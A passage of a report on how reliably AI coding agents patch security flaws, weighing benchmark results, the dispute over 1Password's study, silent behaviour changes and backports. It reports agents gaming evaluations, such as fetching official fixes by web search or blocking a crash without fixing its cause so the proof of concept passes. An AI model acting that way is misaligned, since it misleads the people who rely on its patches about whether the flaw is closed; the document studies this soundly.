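How much publishing a fix raises the chance of attack depends on what attackers already know. Rogers had published complete proofs of concept for cJSON, so attackers could learn very little from Debian's patches. Publishing a fix is much easier to justify in that situation than when only the finder knows about the flaw. For a private flaw, the publisher should first work out how the fix will reach users, though waiting is also risky because other people with agents may find the same flaw.

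### Three places where cJSON might run

**A web service.** Suppose a company's server accepts JSON editing instructions from anyone on the internet. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-67217*, an attacker can send instructions that delete data even though the library reports that the edit failed. If the server assumes a failed edit changed nothing, it will keep using the damaged document. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10% a year and the damage would be $200,000. The good patch then avoids $16,000 a year in expected damage. The company can restore the old version within minutes, so a breakage might cost $5,000. At a 3% chance of breakage, the expected cost is $150, so the company should patch.

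It can also protect itself sooner by changing its own code. cJSON's documentation recommends applying edits to a copy of the document and keeping the copy only if every edit succeeds, which prevents this data loss without changing the library. Limiting how deeply documents can nest would help with another flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-67216* describes a document of a few hundred bytes, nested about 40 levels deep, that takes hours to compare with an identical one. The time roughly doubles with each level, so a limit of 20 levels would make the comparison about a million times faster. The limit wouldn't stop the flaw in Debian's *CVE-2026-67215*, because the editing instructions create the deep nesting after cJSON has read the document.

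To patch an **embedded device**, the manufacturer has to build new firmware and get it onto devices that may be in customers' homes. If a bad update stops them from starting, the manufacturer may have to replace them. Suppose an attack has a 1% yearly chance and would cost $500,000, and a failed update would cost $1 million. The good patch avoids $4,000, but its 3% chance of breakage has an expected cost of $30,000, so sending it to every device at once would be a mistake. If trying it on a small group first limits the cost of a failure to $50,000, the expected cost of breakage drops to $1,500 and the patch becomes worthwhile.

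The details of the device can matter more than the description of the flaw. The flaw that CERT Polska reported can let an attacker run code on 32-bit systems, which include many microcontrollers. But the attack needs a text with about 859 million control characters. Each takes five extra characters to print, which brings the total just past the largest number that a 32-bit counter can hold, so the program reserves too little memory. A device with a few megabytes of memory can't store a text that large, so its manufacturer can safely leave this flaw alone.

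Conversely, a fix that an agent has tested only on a server could still leave a small device open to a crash. Rogers's measurements imply that cJSON's copying function uses roughly 96 bytes per level in an ordinary unoptimised build, so it could use nearly a megabyte before reaching its limit of 10,000 levels. That is fine on a typical server but far more than many small devices set aside for nested calls.

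**An unreachable code path.** Suppose a desktop program uses cJSON only to read its own settings file and never calls the editing functions. A scanner will still report the flaws in those functions because it goes by the library's version number. If the yearly chance of a $500,000 attack is 0.01%, the expected yearly loss is $50. The good patch would avoid $40 of that but add an expected $600 in breakage costs, so the developers should leave the code alone.

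They do need to confirm that attackers can't reach it. Rogers states what a program must do to be exposed to each flaw, and small differences can matter. In one case, a server is safe if it passes only the document to the editing function, but vulnerable if it passes the whole request. An agent can search the program for such calls and try to trigger the flaw through the program's real inputs, although a failed attempt doesn't prove that no route exists. A developer could also expose the flaw later by adding a feature. If the developers leave `cJSON_Utils.c` out of the program, the build will fail if anyone tries to use the editing functions.

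## How often an agent's patch closes the flaw

In 2026 tests of recent models, the best agents stopped the known attack about 90% of the time or more, but thorough checks found only 59% to 71% of their repairs correct. On six flaws that needed complex fixes, the average share of correct repairs was 26%. These rates are for patches that nobody had reviewed or corrected, and nearly all the tests used maintained software.

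### Stopping the attack is not fixing the flaw

Many tests of patching agents run the proof-of-concept input against the patched program and count the patch as a success if the program no longer crashes. A patch that stops the crash without fixing the underlying flaw also passes, so the results overstate how many flaws agents repair.

*PatchBench* measures by how much, using 213 tasks drawn from real flaws in 32 C and C++ projects. The researchers kept only flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent can't find the right place from the report alone. Each agent received the report, the PoC and working build tools, but no web access. The researchers then tested each patch with other inputs that trigger the same flaw, compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version, and ran the project's own tests.

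The top three of the eleven agents stopped the original PoC in over 97% of tasks but solved only 57% to 59%. The leader was OpenAI's Codex running the model GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Result of Codex's patch | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Stopped every attacking input and passed the other checks | 59.2% |
| Stopped every attacking input but changed the output or failed another check | 22.5% |
| Failed on at least one attacking input | 18.3% |

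Even the first row slightly overstates how often a patch fully repairs the flaw. When the researchers read the patches that had passed every check, they found that 7.1% of those from Codex left part of the root cause in place, which lowers the share of complete repairs to about 55%.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) reports a similar result from a different check. Maintainers who fix a bug often add tests for the fix. Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, withheld these tests from the agents, and later ran them on the agents' patches. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models they compared, stopped the PoC on 90.2% of the bugs but passed the maintainers' tests on only 60.7%. The tests each project had before the fix did little to distinguish good patches from bad ones, since 94.6% of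 the patches passed them.

A reasonable patch can also fail a maintainer's test because it handles an unusual input differently from the official fix, so Le and colleagues consider the 60.7% a lower bound.

The best results come from Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). This group at Georgia Tech tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and repair flaws. The group read all 630 patches itself. The best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, or 71%, but about a fifth of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong. The flaws came from a wide range of projects and weren't selected for difficulty, which probably explains part of the higher rate.

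### Six complex flaws

The lowest figures come from 1Password, which makes a password manager. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested agents on six serious flaws in software that included the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each official fix had changed several files, functions or code paths. The flaws had become public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Hoodlet said in an interview (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*) that the team also wanted flaws urgent enough for defenders to turn to a language model.

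The team used two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It wrote nine prompts for each flaw and had the models work in three ways: in a single attempt, in repeated attempts with a checking tool, or by exploring freely. With 20 attempts at each combination, this produced 6,480 patches. The team excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

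- 26.0% closed the flaw without other harm.
- 20.1% closed it but wrongly changed what the program does.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. Many of the successes were also fragile. More than a third of the patches in the first two groups blocked one route to the dangerous code but left the code in place, where another input might reach it. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* puts the share of robust fixes at 17%.

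Some prompts contained deliberately wrong information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. The share of clean fixes was 15% with wrong guidance and 31% with correct guidance.

The paper also examines two patches from Patch the Planet, a project in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Mierczuk and colleagues present them as an example of limitations that their testing tool would have helped defenders notice. But Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests in the first week, so two selected patches can't show how often the project's patches fail.

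A human rewrite may not be safer. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post about the study, the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which contained a bug that let a client crash the server.

### The dispute over 1Password's figures

Trail of Bits published a reply in September 2026, and Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. It also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

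The 86% and 26% figures are compatible. Trail of Bits itself says that blocking an exploit is not a full repair, and both *PatchBench* and Le et al. found similar gaps between the two measures. Trail of Bits also has a stake in the argument, because the paper criticises patches from Trail of Bits' own project.

The objection about testing is stronger. In *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 4 of 100 Python flaws when it could only read the code and write a patch, and 41 when it was part of an agent that could run the program and revise its work. An experiment that prohibits testing in some of its prompts will therefore underestimate what a well-equipped agent can do.

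The grading is another weakness. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and flyingpenguin reports that their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also treated each official fix as correct, but the fix for the Linux flaw contained a bug that the kernel's maintainers corrected one commit later. Of the 783 patches for that flaw, 248 contained the same bug, and the graders caught it in only 24 of them.

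Flyingpenguin calls the study disinformation, but the grading errors it describes made the agents look better than they were. If the graders counted all 224 patches they missed as clean fixes, correcting that would lower the overall rate from 26% to about 22%. The errors on the Chrome flaw also favored the agents, because many patches that the graders called clean had only moved the flaw to another part of the code.

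*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticises FLAWED's scholarship. FLAWED says there is very little earlier work in its area, which Hussain disputes, and it calls comments from three people in the industry "peer review". Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, asked for a correction or retraction. These are good reasons to trust FLAWED less, but they don't show whether the true rate is higher or lower than reported.

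1Password updated the work on 26 October 2026, and Hoodlet did not co-write the updates. The three main percentages stayed the same. The company now acknowledges feedback that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, and it puts more emphasis on the quality of the information agents receive. Its August headline had been that AI-generated patches still need expert human review.

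The most important figure in this dispute, the fix rate with correct guidance, is still unsettled. Flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% from the August paper, while 1Password now gives 31%. It is unclear why the figures differ, and they may not measure the same thing. If 31% is right, misleading prompts explain little of the poor result, because correct guidance raises the average by only five points. If 65% is right, well-informed agents did about as well on these flaws as on the other tests, and most of the failures came from bad instructions. The rate with wrong guidance is about 15% in both versions, so checking a bug report before giving it to an agent is worthwhile.

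### Why the rates differ

| Test | Flaws | Stopped the known attack | Passed the full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 63, varied | About 89% | About 71% |
| Le and colleagues | 112, varied | 90% | 61% |
| *PatchBench* | 213, hard to locate | 97% | 59% |
| Bui and colleagues | 100, in Python | Not given per agent | 41% |
| 1Password | 6, complex | 86% (Trail of Bits' count) | 26% |

The first four rows give the best agent's result in each test, and the last gives an average over good and bad prompts. The 41% comes from a model released in 2025, so it isn't evidence that Python flaws are harder to repair. The gap between stopping an attack and fixing the flaw may be smaller in Python. Across all the tools Bui and colleagues tried, only 15 of the 119 patches that stopped the exploit failed the project's functional tests.

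**Memorised fixes** can inflate the scores. The official fix for an old public flaw may be in a model's training data, so an agent may recall the fix instead of working it out. SEC-bench, the older test set, uses 300 public flaws, and Codex stopped the PoC in 97.3% of them. *PatchBench* found that 25% of three agents' patches on that set were nearly the same as the original developers' fixes. The share fell to 11% when the models saw only the relevant code and had no tools.

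Some of these matches are probably coincidence, because a small bug may have only one obvious fix. To rule out copying, *PatchBench* moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. Near-copies then almost disappeared. These results are a better guide to abandoned software, where the model has no existing fix to remember if nobody has fixed the flaw.

Agents' scores can also be inflated when they have access to the answer. Le and colleagues describe an agent that used web search to fetch the official fix within its first four actions. Another found a near-identical fix in the project's history, and a third read a configuration file that pointed to the answer. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) advises buyers of patching tools to ask whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history when it was tested.

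These searches spoil a test, but in real work an agent repairing an abandoned package should look for a fix in forks and Linux distributions before writing its own. It should then check any fix it finds, since several of the unmerged patches in cJSON's repository introduced new bugs.

Faulty tests can lower scores too. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, an agent wrote a correct patch but also added its own tests, which clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the software running the experiment recorded a failure. Such clashes affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run before the researchers corrected for them.

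Spending limits explain little of the difference, at least on *PatchBench*. *PatchBench* gave each agent $5 per task, then tried $25. Codex's score rose from 59.2% to 61.5% at $15 and no further. Every run used a medium reasoning setting, so the experiment doesn't show what longer reasoning would achieve. Using more agents also has limits, because all eleven failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks. Even picking the best of their eleven patches for each task would have solved only 69%.

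1Password paid an average of $2.11 or $2.81 per attempt, depending on the model. At a clean-fix rate of 26%, that is roughly $10 per clean patch, but someone still has to work out which of about four patches is clean.

**Newer models** make the biggest difference. With the same agent software, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of the *PatchBench* tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%. Team Atlanta's best result was 71%, compared with 52% for a 2025 agent on the same crashes. In Le and colleagues' results, the pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose by 17 percentage points from Claude Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, while the rate of stopping the PoC rose by 12.5 points. These figures don't support their claim that newer models improve only marginally on the maintainers' tests. Stronger models than any in these studies are now available, so current agents probably do better than the table suggests.

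### How human fixes compare

About 7% of human security fixes also leave the flaw partly open, according to a study that Lbath and colleagues cite. Codex's patches failed on at least one attacking input in 18.3% of the *PatchBench* tasks, more than twice that rate.

That comparison is unfair to the agent in one respect, because projects had already adopted the human fixes, while the agent's patches were first drafts on hard cases. Among the Codex patches that passed all of *PatchBench*'s checks, 7.1% were incomplete, almost the same as the human rate. Good checking might therefore bring agents' patches close to the standard of adopted human fixes. But *PatchBench* compared patches with a known correct repair, which someone repairing an abandoned package doesn't have.

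Codex stopped the attacks but failed another check in 22.5% of tasks. There is no equivalent figure for human developers, because the 7% covers only incomplete fixes. Human developers also break things, as the history of cJSON shows.

Maintainers have also accepted many fixes from agents. By October 2025, Google DeepMind's patching agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. This is good evidence that an agent's work can meet a project's standards, but the total doesn't give a success rate because it leaves out any patches that people rejected or corrected.

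### What the rates mean for abandoned code

None of these studies measured how well agents repair abandoned software, and their selection criteria tend to exclude it. *PatchBench* required a test suite that still compiles and a working setup for generating test inputs. Le and colleagues required a project that builds and runs its tests in under half an hour, and an official fix that came with new tests. They acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents better-maintained projects.

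They also tested an older model without the instructions for building and testing each project. On C and C++ bugs, the share of patches that stopped the PoC fell from 92% to 72%, and the share that passed the maintainers' tests fell from 36% to 28%. The second drop is only two bugs out of 25, so it could be chance. Results for Go and Rust projects changed little, probably because nearly all of these projects use the same standard commands. An old C library with an unusual build process is therefore likely to give an agent more trouble than an old Go package.

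A readable PoC mostly made the agent better at stopping that particular example. When the researchers gave the agent a PoC written as Go code, the share of patches that stopped it rose from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

An abandoned project has nobody to correct a mistaken report, so whoever runs the agent should give it the crash report and the proof of concept, and label any theory about the cause as unconfirmed.

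Failed patches will also be harder to spot. A third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC failed tests that maintainers had written alongside the official fix. A flaw that nobody has fixed has no such tests. A reviewer would see that the patch stops the PoC and passes the old tests, and could easily conclude that it closes the flaw.

Some abandoned code should be easier to repair than the code in these studies. Many of the most depended-on abandoned packages are tiny, and Wheeler notes that AI can be especially good at fixes confined to one line or a few neighbouring lines. An agent might do much better than 59% on such packages, though nobody has tested this.

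For more complicated code, the *PatchBench* results can replace the invented figures in the earlier example of a company facing $10,000 a year in expected attack losses. Codex's patches withstood the attacking inputs in 81.7% of tasks, close to the 80% assumed for the good patch. But they failed the checks on normal behaviour in 29.1% of tasks, compared with an assumed 3% chance of breakage. If each failure cost the company $20,000, the patch would avoid $8,170 of attack losses in the first year but add $5,820 in expected breakage, leaving a net benefit of $2,350. That is about a third of the good patch's $7,400, and the shortfall comes from damage to normal behaviour. The estimate is pessimistic because many of those failures would cost far less than $20,000.

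## Patches that change behaviour without anyone noticing

A patch can fix a flaw and still make the program give its ordinary users wrong results. If the program doesn't crash and its tests pass, those results can end up in stored files, reports or encryption keys long before anyone traces them to the patch.

Agents' patches rarely add new crashes, but they often change a program's output. In *PatchBench*, Codex's patches caused no new memory errors on harmless inputs in 98.1% of tasks, but the patched program's output matched that of a correctly repaired one in only 80.3%. Sanitizers, the usual tools for detecting memory errors, report when a running program misuses memory, but they don't check whether its output is correct.

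### What users rely on

Once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each behaviour they can observe, even if it is undocumented or a bug. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright.

In 2010, the developers of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, made its memory-copying function faster by changing the order in which it copied data on some processors. The change didn't affect programs that followed the documentation, which had always forbidden using the function when the source and destination overlap. Adobe's Flash Player used it that way anyway, and its sound became distorted. The library's developers later gave programs built for older versions a copying function that tolerates overlap.

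They could make that choice because users complained to them and they knew why the function worked as it did. When a project's maintainers have left, the evidence of what users rely on is scattered across the documentation, the tests, old bug reports and the code of other programs. An agent can read the public evidence, but many programs that use a package are private. The evidence may also be ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether cJSON accepts numbers such as 01 on purpose or by mistake.

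*EviRepair* (2026) describes a repair agent that, before editing anything, lists the inputs the patch must block and the legitimate inputs and compatibility requirements it must not break. The agent accepts only patches that meet both sets of requirements. This is much better than working from a crash report alone, but in an abandoned project nobody can tell the agent what it has left off the list.

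A company that patches its own copy of a package can more easily tell whether the patch changes behaviour it relies on than someone who publishes a patch for everyone. The company can look at the data it sends to the package and check what its own programs do with the results, while a publisher has to guess what thousands of strangers rely on.

### How a crash became a wrong answer

The clearest example in *PatchBench* is CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language that developers embed in other programs. mruby's compiler translates a script into simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out.

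Both stages have to follow the same rule for passing arguments, the values a script gives to a function. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each in its own register, a numbered storage slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them all into a list, called an array, and puts that in a single register.

The flaw affects assignments that replace part of a piece of text. The new value counts as an argument, and any keyword arguments (named options) take up one more place. If a script uses keyword arguments, the compiler should therefore start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, because 13 + 2 = 15. One line of the compiler sets this limit correctly, but a later line checks for 14 instead. A script with 13 ordinary arguments then goes wrong as follows:

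1. The compiler leaves the 15 values unpacked, each in its own register.
2. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments and treats them as packed.
3. It opens the first value as if it were the array containing all the others. If that value is a plain number, the program reads memory it shouldn't, and the sanitizer reports a crash.

mruby's developers corrected the check in the compiler. The crash report mentioned only the virtual machine, however, because the compiler had finished its work by then. An agent added a check at the place where the crash occurred, to make sure that the first value was an array before opening it. The PoC stopped crashing.

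The agent's patch protects only one of several routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes the invalid read. The check also doesn't help when the first value really is an array. If the script passes 15 values and the first is an array of three numbers, the function receives only those three numbers and calculates its answer from them, with no error message.

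The original program would have given the same wrong answer in that case, so the agent didn't create the error. But the patch removed the crash, which was the best clue that something was wrong in the compiler. Few legitimate scripts pass 13 arguments in an assignment, so this mistake would probably hurt few users.

Agents often patch the place where the program crashed, even when the cause is elsewhere. In the older SEC-bench test set, which includes the mruby flaw, 81% of Codex's patches changed a function listed in the crash report. The developers had fixed 92 of the flaws outside the listed functions, but 64% of Codex's patches for those flaws still changed a listed function and passed the PoC.

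### Four kinds of faulty patch

*PatchBench* examined patches that stopped the original PoC but failed a later check, and found four recurring mistakes.

The most common failure of this kind was blocking the symptom without fixing its cause, which accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 failures and 47 of Claude Code's 87. In rdkit, a chemistry toolkit, Codex enlarged an array just before the program would have written past its end. The malformed values that caused the problem could still reach other arrays, so other inputs could still crash the program. Ordinary users would see no difference, but whoever installed the patch would wrongly believe the flaw was fixed.

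Other patches block every known attack but don't fix the source of the wrong results. The assimp library reads 3D model files, in which surfaces are made of many small faces. One of its loops could skip an invalid face without advancing its counter, and the program then wrote past the end of an array. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but changed the model's layout and the number of faces the library returned. A program that stores a colour for each face by its position in the list could then colour the wrong faces.

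Some agents stop a crash by deleting the code that crashes. This can be the right fix, such as removing the second release when a program releases the same memory twice. But in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, the agent Buttercup avoided an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections. A monitoring tool built on nDPI would keep running without those details, and any alarm that depended on them would no longer go off.

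The fourth mistake is rejecting valid input, which is less common because agents' checks are more often too narrow than too broad. Le and colleagues give an example from PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of values between two endpoints. PHP represents each type of value by a number, such as 5 for a decimal, 6 for text and 7 for an array. The faulty code added the numbers for the two endpoints' types and treated both endpoints as text if the total was at least 12. The numbers for a decimal and an array also add up to 12, so the function could try to read text that wasn't there and crash.

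PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. Le and colleagues compare this with a more defensive patch that raises an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept by converting the text to a number and counting down from 9.9. Only a test that the developers added with their own fix reveals the difference.

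Human developers make this mistake too. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of flaws that needed several patches, describes a Linux patch that added a check on the names of virtual network devices and later had to be corrected. The checking function returned the number Linux had assigned to the device, but the patch treated any result other than zero as an error. As a result, a program that asked Linux to number its devices automatically could create device 0 but not device 1. A test with only one device would have missed the bug.

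1Password found subtler changes in its tests on complex flaws. Some patches altered how the program interprets expressions, such as formulas or search conditions, so an expression the user hadn't changed could mean something different.

Other patches replaced an allowlist, which accepts only the items on it, with a denylist, which accepts everything except the items on it. The program now accepts items that are on neither list, which it used to refuse. No legitimate user would complain, because everything that worked before still works.

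A project's tests and a search for further crashes won't catch all of these mistakes. *PatchBench* also compared output, which caught 18 (one in eight) of the 144 Codex patches that passed every other check. The researchers read all 18 and confirmed that they were wrong. The tasks were difficult, so the proportion may be lower for simple flaws.

### Debian's guessable keys

A person made the best-known silent change in security software. In 2006, the developer who maintained Debian's copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, wanted to stop warnings from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors. The warnings were about OpenSSL using memory before the program had stored anything in it, and they made it harder for people to debug their own software.

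He traced them to two identical lines in the random number generator, each of which mixed the contents of a block of memory into the generator's state. In one function, the block could contain leftover data that served as a little extra randomness, so removing the line there did no harm. The generator got its real randomness through the other function. He asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing both lines, saying he didn't know what effect this would have. He removed them after an OpenSSL developer replied in favour of doing so if it helped with debugging.

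After that, the only input that still varied was the process ID, a number Linux assigns to each running program. By default it had at most 32,768 possible values. For a given kind of key and processor, an attacker could generate every key an affected machine might have produced and try them all.

The changed package entered Debian's development branch in September 2006 and later reached Ubuntu and other systems based on Debian. Debian announced the flaw 20 months later, on 13 May 2008. Until then the keys had worked normally, and each looked random on its own. Installing the corrected library didn't repair existing keys, so administrators had to find and replace every weak one. They also had to replace any DSA key (a type used for digital signatures) that had been generated on a safe machine but used to sign something on an affected one.

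An agent that repairs a flaw is under similar pressure to produce a clean report. The *PatchBench* prompt tells the agent to fix the root cause and keep the program working correctly, but its verification commands only compile the program and run the PoC, and it describes a valid fix as one that eliminates any sanitizer errors or crashes. Le and colleagues warn that developers increasingly train models on attempts that passed such tests. If those attempts include patches that stop the crash without fixing its cause, later models learn to write more of them.

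The comparison has limits. The Debian developer was responding to a warning about code that had no security flaw, so he should have left it alone. Agents usually work on flaws that an attacker could exploit, and doing nothing leaves those open. He also had no reward for silencing the tool. He did ask the people who knew the code, but their answer didn't prevent the mistake, so consulting maintainers is less of a safeguard than it seems.

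An agent could also have tested the change with little effort. If process IDs were random, generating a little over 200 keys would have given an even chance of finding two identical ones. But someone has to think of that test, and a warning about unused memory gives no reason to compare keys.

### When a fix has to break something

A good patch can change behaviour. Every security fix changes what happens to an attacker's input, and some also have to break legitimate uses.

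In 2022 Python's developers fixed a flaw that let an attacker tie up a server by sending it an extremely long number. Converting text to a number took far longer as the number of digits grew, so they set a default limit of 4,300 digits. This broke some mathematical programs that used longer numbers, but Python raises an error that mentions the limit, and the documentation explains how to change it.

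A correct fix for one of the flaws that 1Password tested could also break existing programs. Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java, passed user input to a component that evaluates expressions, which could let an attacker run code. Both models often tried to make the input safe by escaping certain characters (marking them as ordinary text), but an attacker might get past this with an input that the patch doesn't cover. 1Password says the right fix is to switch to a restricted evaluator. Applications that use the features it leaves out would then have to change, but closing the flaw would justify that.

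An intended change can also make more inputs work. With the official mruby fix, some scripts that used to crash or give wrong answers run correctly. *PatchBench* therefore compares the program an agent has patched with a correctly repaired version instead of the original. Someone repairing an abandoned package usually has only the original to compare with, so the comparison will flag both intended and accidental changes.

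The agent should therefore state, before anyone tests the patch, which existing uses the patch will break on purpose and why. A reviewer can then judge whether those losses are necessary and treat any other change in behaviour as a probable mistake. If the patch has to refuse an input, it should raise a clear error and never silently return an altered result. The defensive PHP patch broke a legitimate use by accident, but it raised an error that a user could report.

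### How long the damage stays hidden

How soon anyone notices a change depends on how often it affects real data and whether the program reports an error. Suppose a patch affects one document in 10,000 and a company processes 500 documents a day. The company will process an affected document every 20 days on average, and will learn of the problem then if the program rejects the document with an error.

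If the program produces wrong results instead, and staff notice only one in 50, they will take about 1,000 days on average to notice the first one. By then the company will have about 50 wrong results. A two-week trial of the patch would reveal the rejection about half the time, but the wrong results only about 1% of the time.

Apart from the Debian case, the times in this table are estimates based on how each change works.

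| Change | What people downstream see | When they probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom guarded, as in rdkit | Nothing unusual | When someone attacks or reports the flaw by another route |
| Results altered, as in assimp | Different output with no error | When someone compares it with older output, possibly years later |
| Function deleted, as in nDPI | Missing details and alarms that never go off | Within days if staff use those details daily, otherwise after a missed attack |
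| Valid input rejected, as in PHP | An error | The first time someone uses that input, which could take a year for an annual job |
| Allowlist turned into a denylist | Nothing unusual | When someone misuses an item that the program used to refuse |
| Randomness lost, as in Debian | Keys that appear to work | After 20 months in Debian's case |

The person who notices the change in behaviour may be several dependencies away from the patched package and will probably suspect their own program first. If they installed the patch along with dozens of other updates, they also have to work out which update caused the problem.

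Removing the patch restores the program's old behaviour, but any wrong results or weak keys produced while it was in place remain until somebody finds and replaces them. Some users may also have adapted to the patched behaviour. If a program now adjusts for assimp's changed face count, for instance, restoring the old count would break it again.

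## Backports, upgrades and rewrites

If someone has already fixed a flaw in a newer version of the same code, an agent can backport that fix instead of inventing its own. It can also upgrade a dependency, or translate the whole program into a language that prevents memory errors. The risk of breaking something usually grows from backport to upgrade to rewrite, because a backport may change five lines and a rewrite changes all of them. But the risk also depends on what the agent can check its work against. A rewrite has an advantage here because the old program still runs, so the agent can compare the new program's behavior with it.

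### Backports

To backport a fix, the agent has to find the matching place in the older code and fit the fix to it. It doesn't have to find the cause of the flaw or decide how the program should behave. In the easiest cases, the fix applies unchanged. In harder ones, the code has since moved or its names have changed. In the hardest, the older program has a different structure, so the agent has to add or remove lines.

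A fix that is correct in the new version can be wrong in the old one. *PortGPT* (2025), which describes a backporting agent of that name, gives the example of a fix that copies at most 63 characters into a block of memory and puts an end marker in the 64th position. If the block in the older version holds only 32 characters, the same fix compiles but still lets an attacker write past its end.

PortGPT splits a fix into separate edits and uses the project's version history to look for the right place for each. It needs the history because the function named in the fix may not exist in the older version. In one Linux case, the history showed that developers had created the function by moving code out of another file, so in the older version the fix belonged in that file. PortGPT then adapts each edit, compiles the result and uses any error messages to correct it.

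The researchers tried PortGPT on 18 security fixes for Linux 6.1, an older version that still receives repairs. These were hard cases, because earlier attempts to backport them had failed and nobody had resolved the conflicts. The agent succeeded on nine. The researchers checked and submitted these, and the kernel's maintainers merged them all. Of the other nine, seven failed because the code's structure had changed too much. The last two applied unchanged but broke something that used to work.

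The perfect record therefore covers only patches that had already passed the researchers' checks. The agent succeeded 50% of the time, and 10 times out of 16 in a similar trial on Ubuntu. An abandoned project has neither the researchers nor the kernel's maintainers to catch the failures.

In larger tests, success falls quickly as the versions diverge. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five tools on 1,234 backports. The best tool succeeded on 85.2% of the fixes that needed no changes to their code, but only 24.0% of those that needed structural changes. For instance, one change to Linux added a field to a data structure that GrapheneOS, a phone operating system, didn't have. The backport had to pass the value through a chain of four functions instead, and even the best tool failed.

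The 85.2% also suggests that developers should first try copying a fix across with Git, the program most projects use to record changes, and turn to an agent only if that fails. Git can copy the fix by itself when the code hasn't changed. Developers still have to test the result, as the two broken Linux backports and the 32-character example show.

Both studies used models that are now old, so current agents probably do better. On *PortGPT*'s own set of 146 difficult backports, though, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the number of successes only from 91 to 92. The agent's tools made more difference:

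| What the agent had | Share of the 146 it backported |
|---|---|
| All its tools | 62% |
| No project history | 55% |
| No compiler | 50% |
| No project history and no tool for finding names in the code | 45% |

People who repair abandoned software often lack these things. A vendored copy usually comes without its history, and very old code may no longer compile. It is therefore worth recovering the original repository and getting the old version to build before starting the backport.

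The agent can check a backport against the original fix, any tests that came with it, the proof of concept and other people's backports to nearby versions. Similarity to a human backport isn't enough. Yang and colleagues ran PortGPT's patches for 45 cases and also compared them with the human versions. Each method passed 80% of the patches, but they disagreed on two. One patch passed the comparison but failed when it ran, and the other did the reverse.

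Most of this evidence comes from C programs. *BackportBench* covers 202 backports in packages from PyPI, npm and Maven (the main Java registry), and an agent did better than the older, rule-based tools there too.

### Fixes that never reached a release

Sometimes the fix is already in the project's repository, but users don't have it because nobody put it in a release. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, calls this a backport gap and has searched for such gaps across open-source projects. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he says the results are "in the thousands" and include serious flaws in popular projects.

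Nisimi found that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw. Many of the changes named the security advisory, so an attacker could find them as easily as he did. He blames the process of copying a fix to each supported version, which is largely manual because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects have a label that is supposed to trigger the copying automatically, but people forget to apply it or the automation fails.

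"Thousands" is a loose figure from an interview, and it is unclear how many of the gaps leave users exposed. If developers introduced a flaw after the last release and fixed it before the next one, no release contained it. An agent should therefore run the proof of concept against the released version before treating a gap as real.

Real gaps are good candidates for an agent, because the project's own developers wrote and accepted the fix. They are also common in projects on the way to abandonment, where somebody still merges changes but nobody publishes them. cJSON was in this state in June 2026.

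### Dependency upgrades

If the flaw is in a dependency that still has maintainers, the usual repair is to upgrade to a version that contains the fix. If the dependency is also abandoned, no such version exists unless somebody has released a fork.

Most packages number their releases with three numbers, such as 2.4.1. By convention, developers raise the last number for bug fixes, the middle one for new features that don't break existing uses, and the first for breaking changes, which force some users to change their own code. Package managers rely on this convention. For example, if a developer specifies `^2.4.1` for a dependency, npm accepts any later version below 3.0.0.

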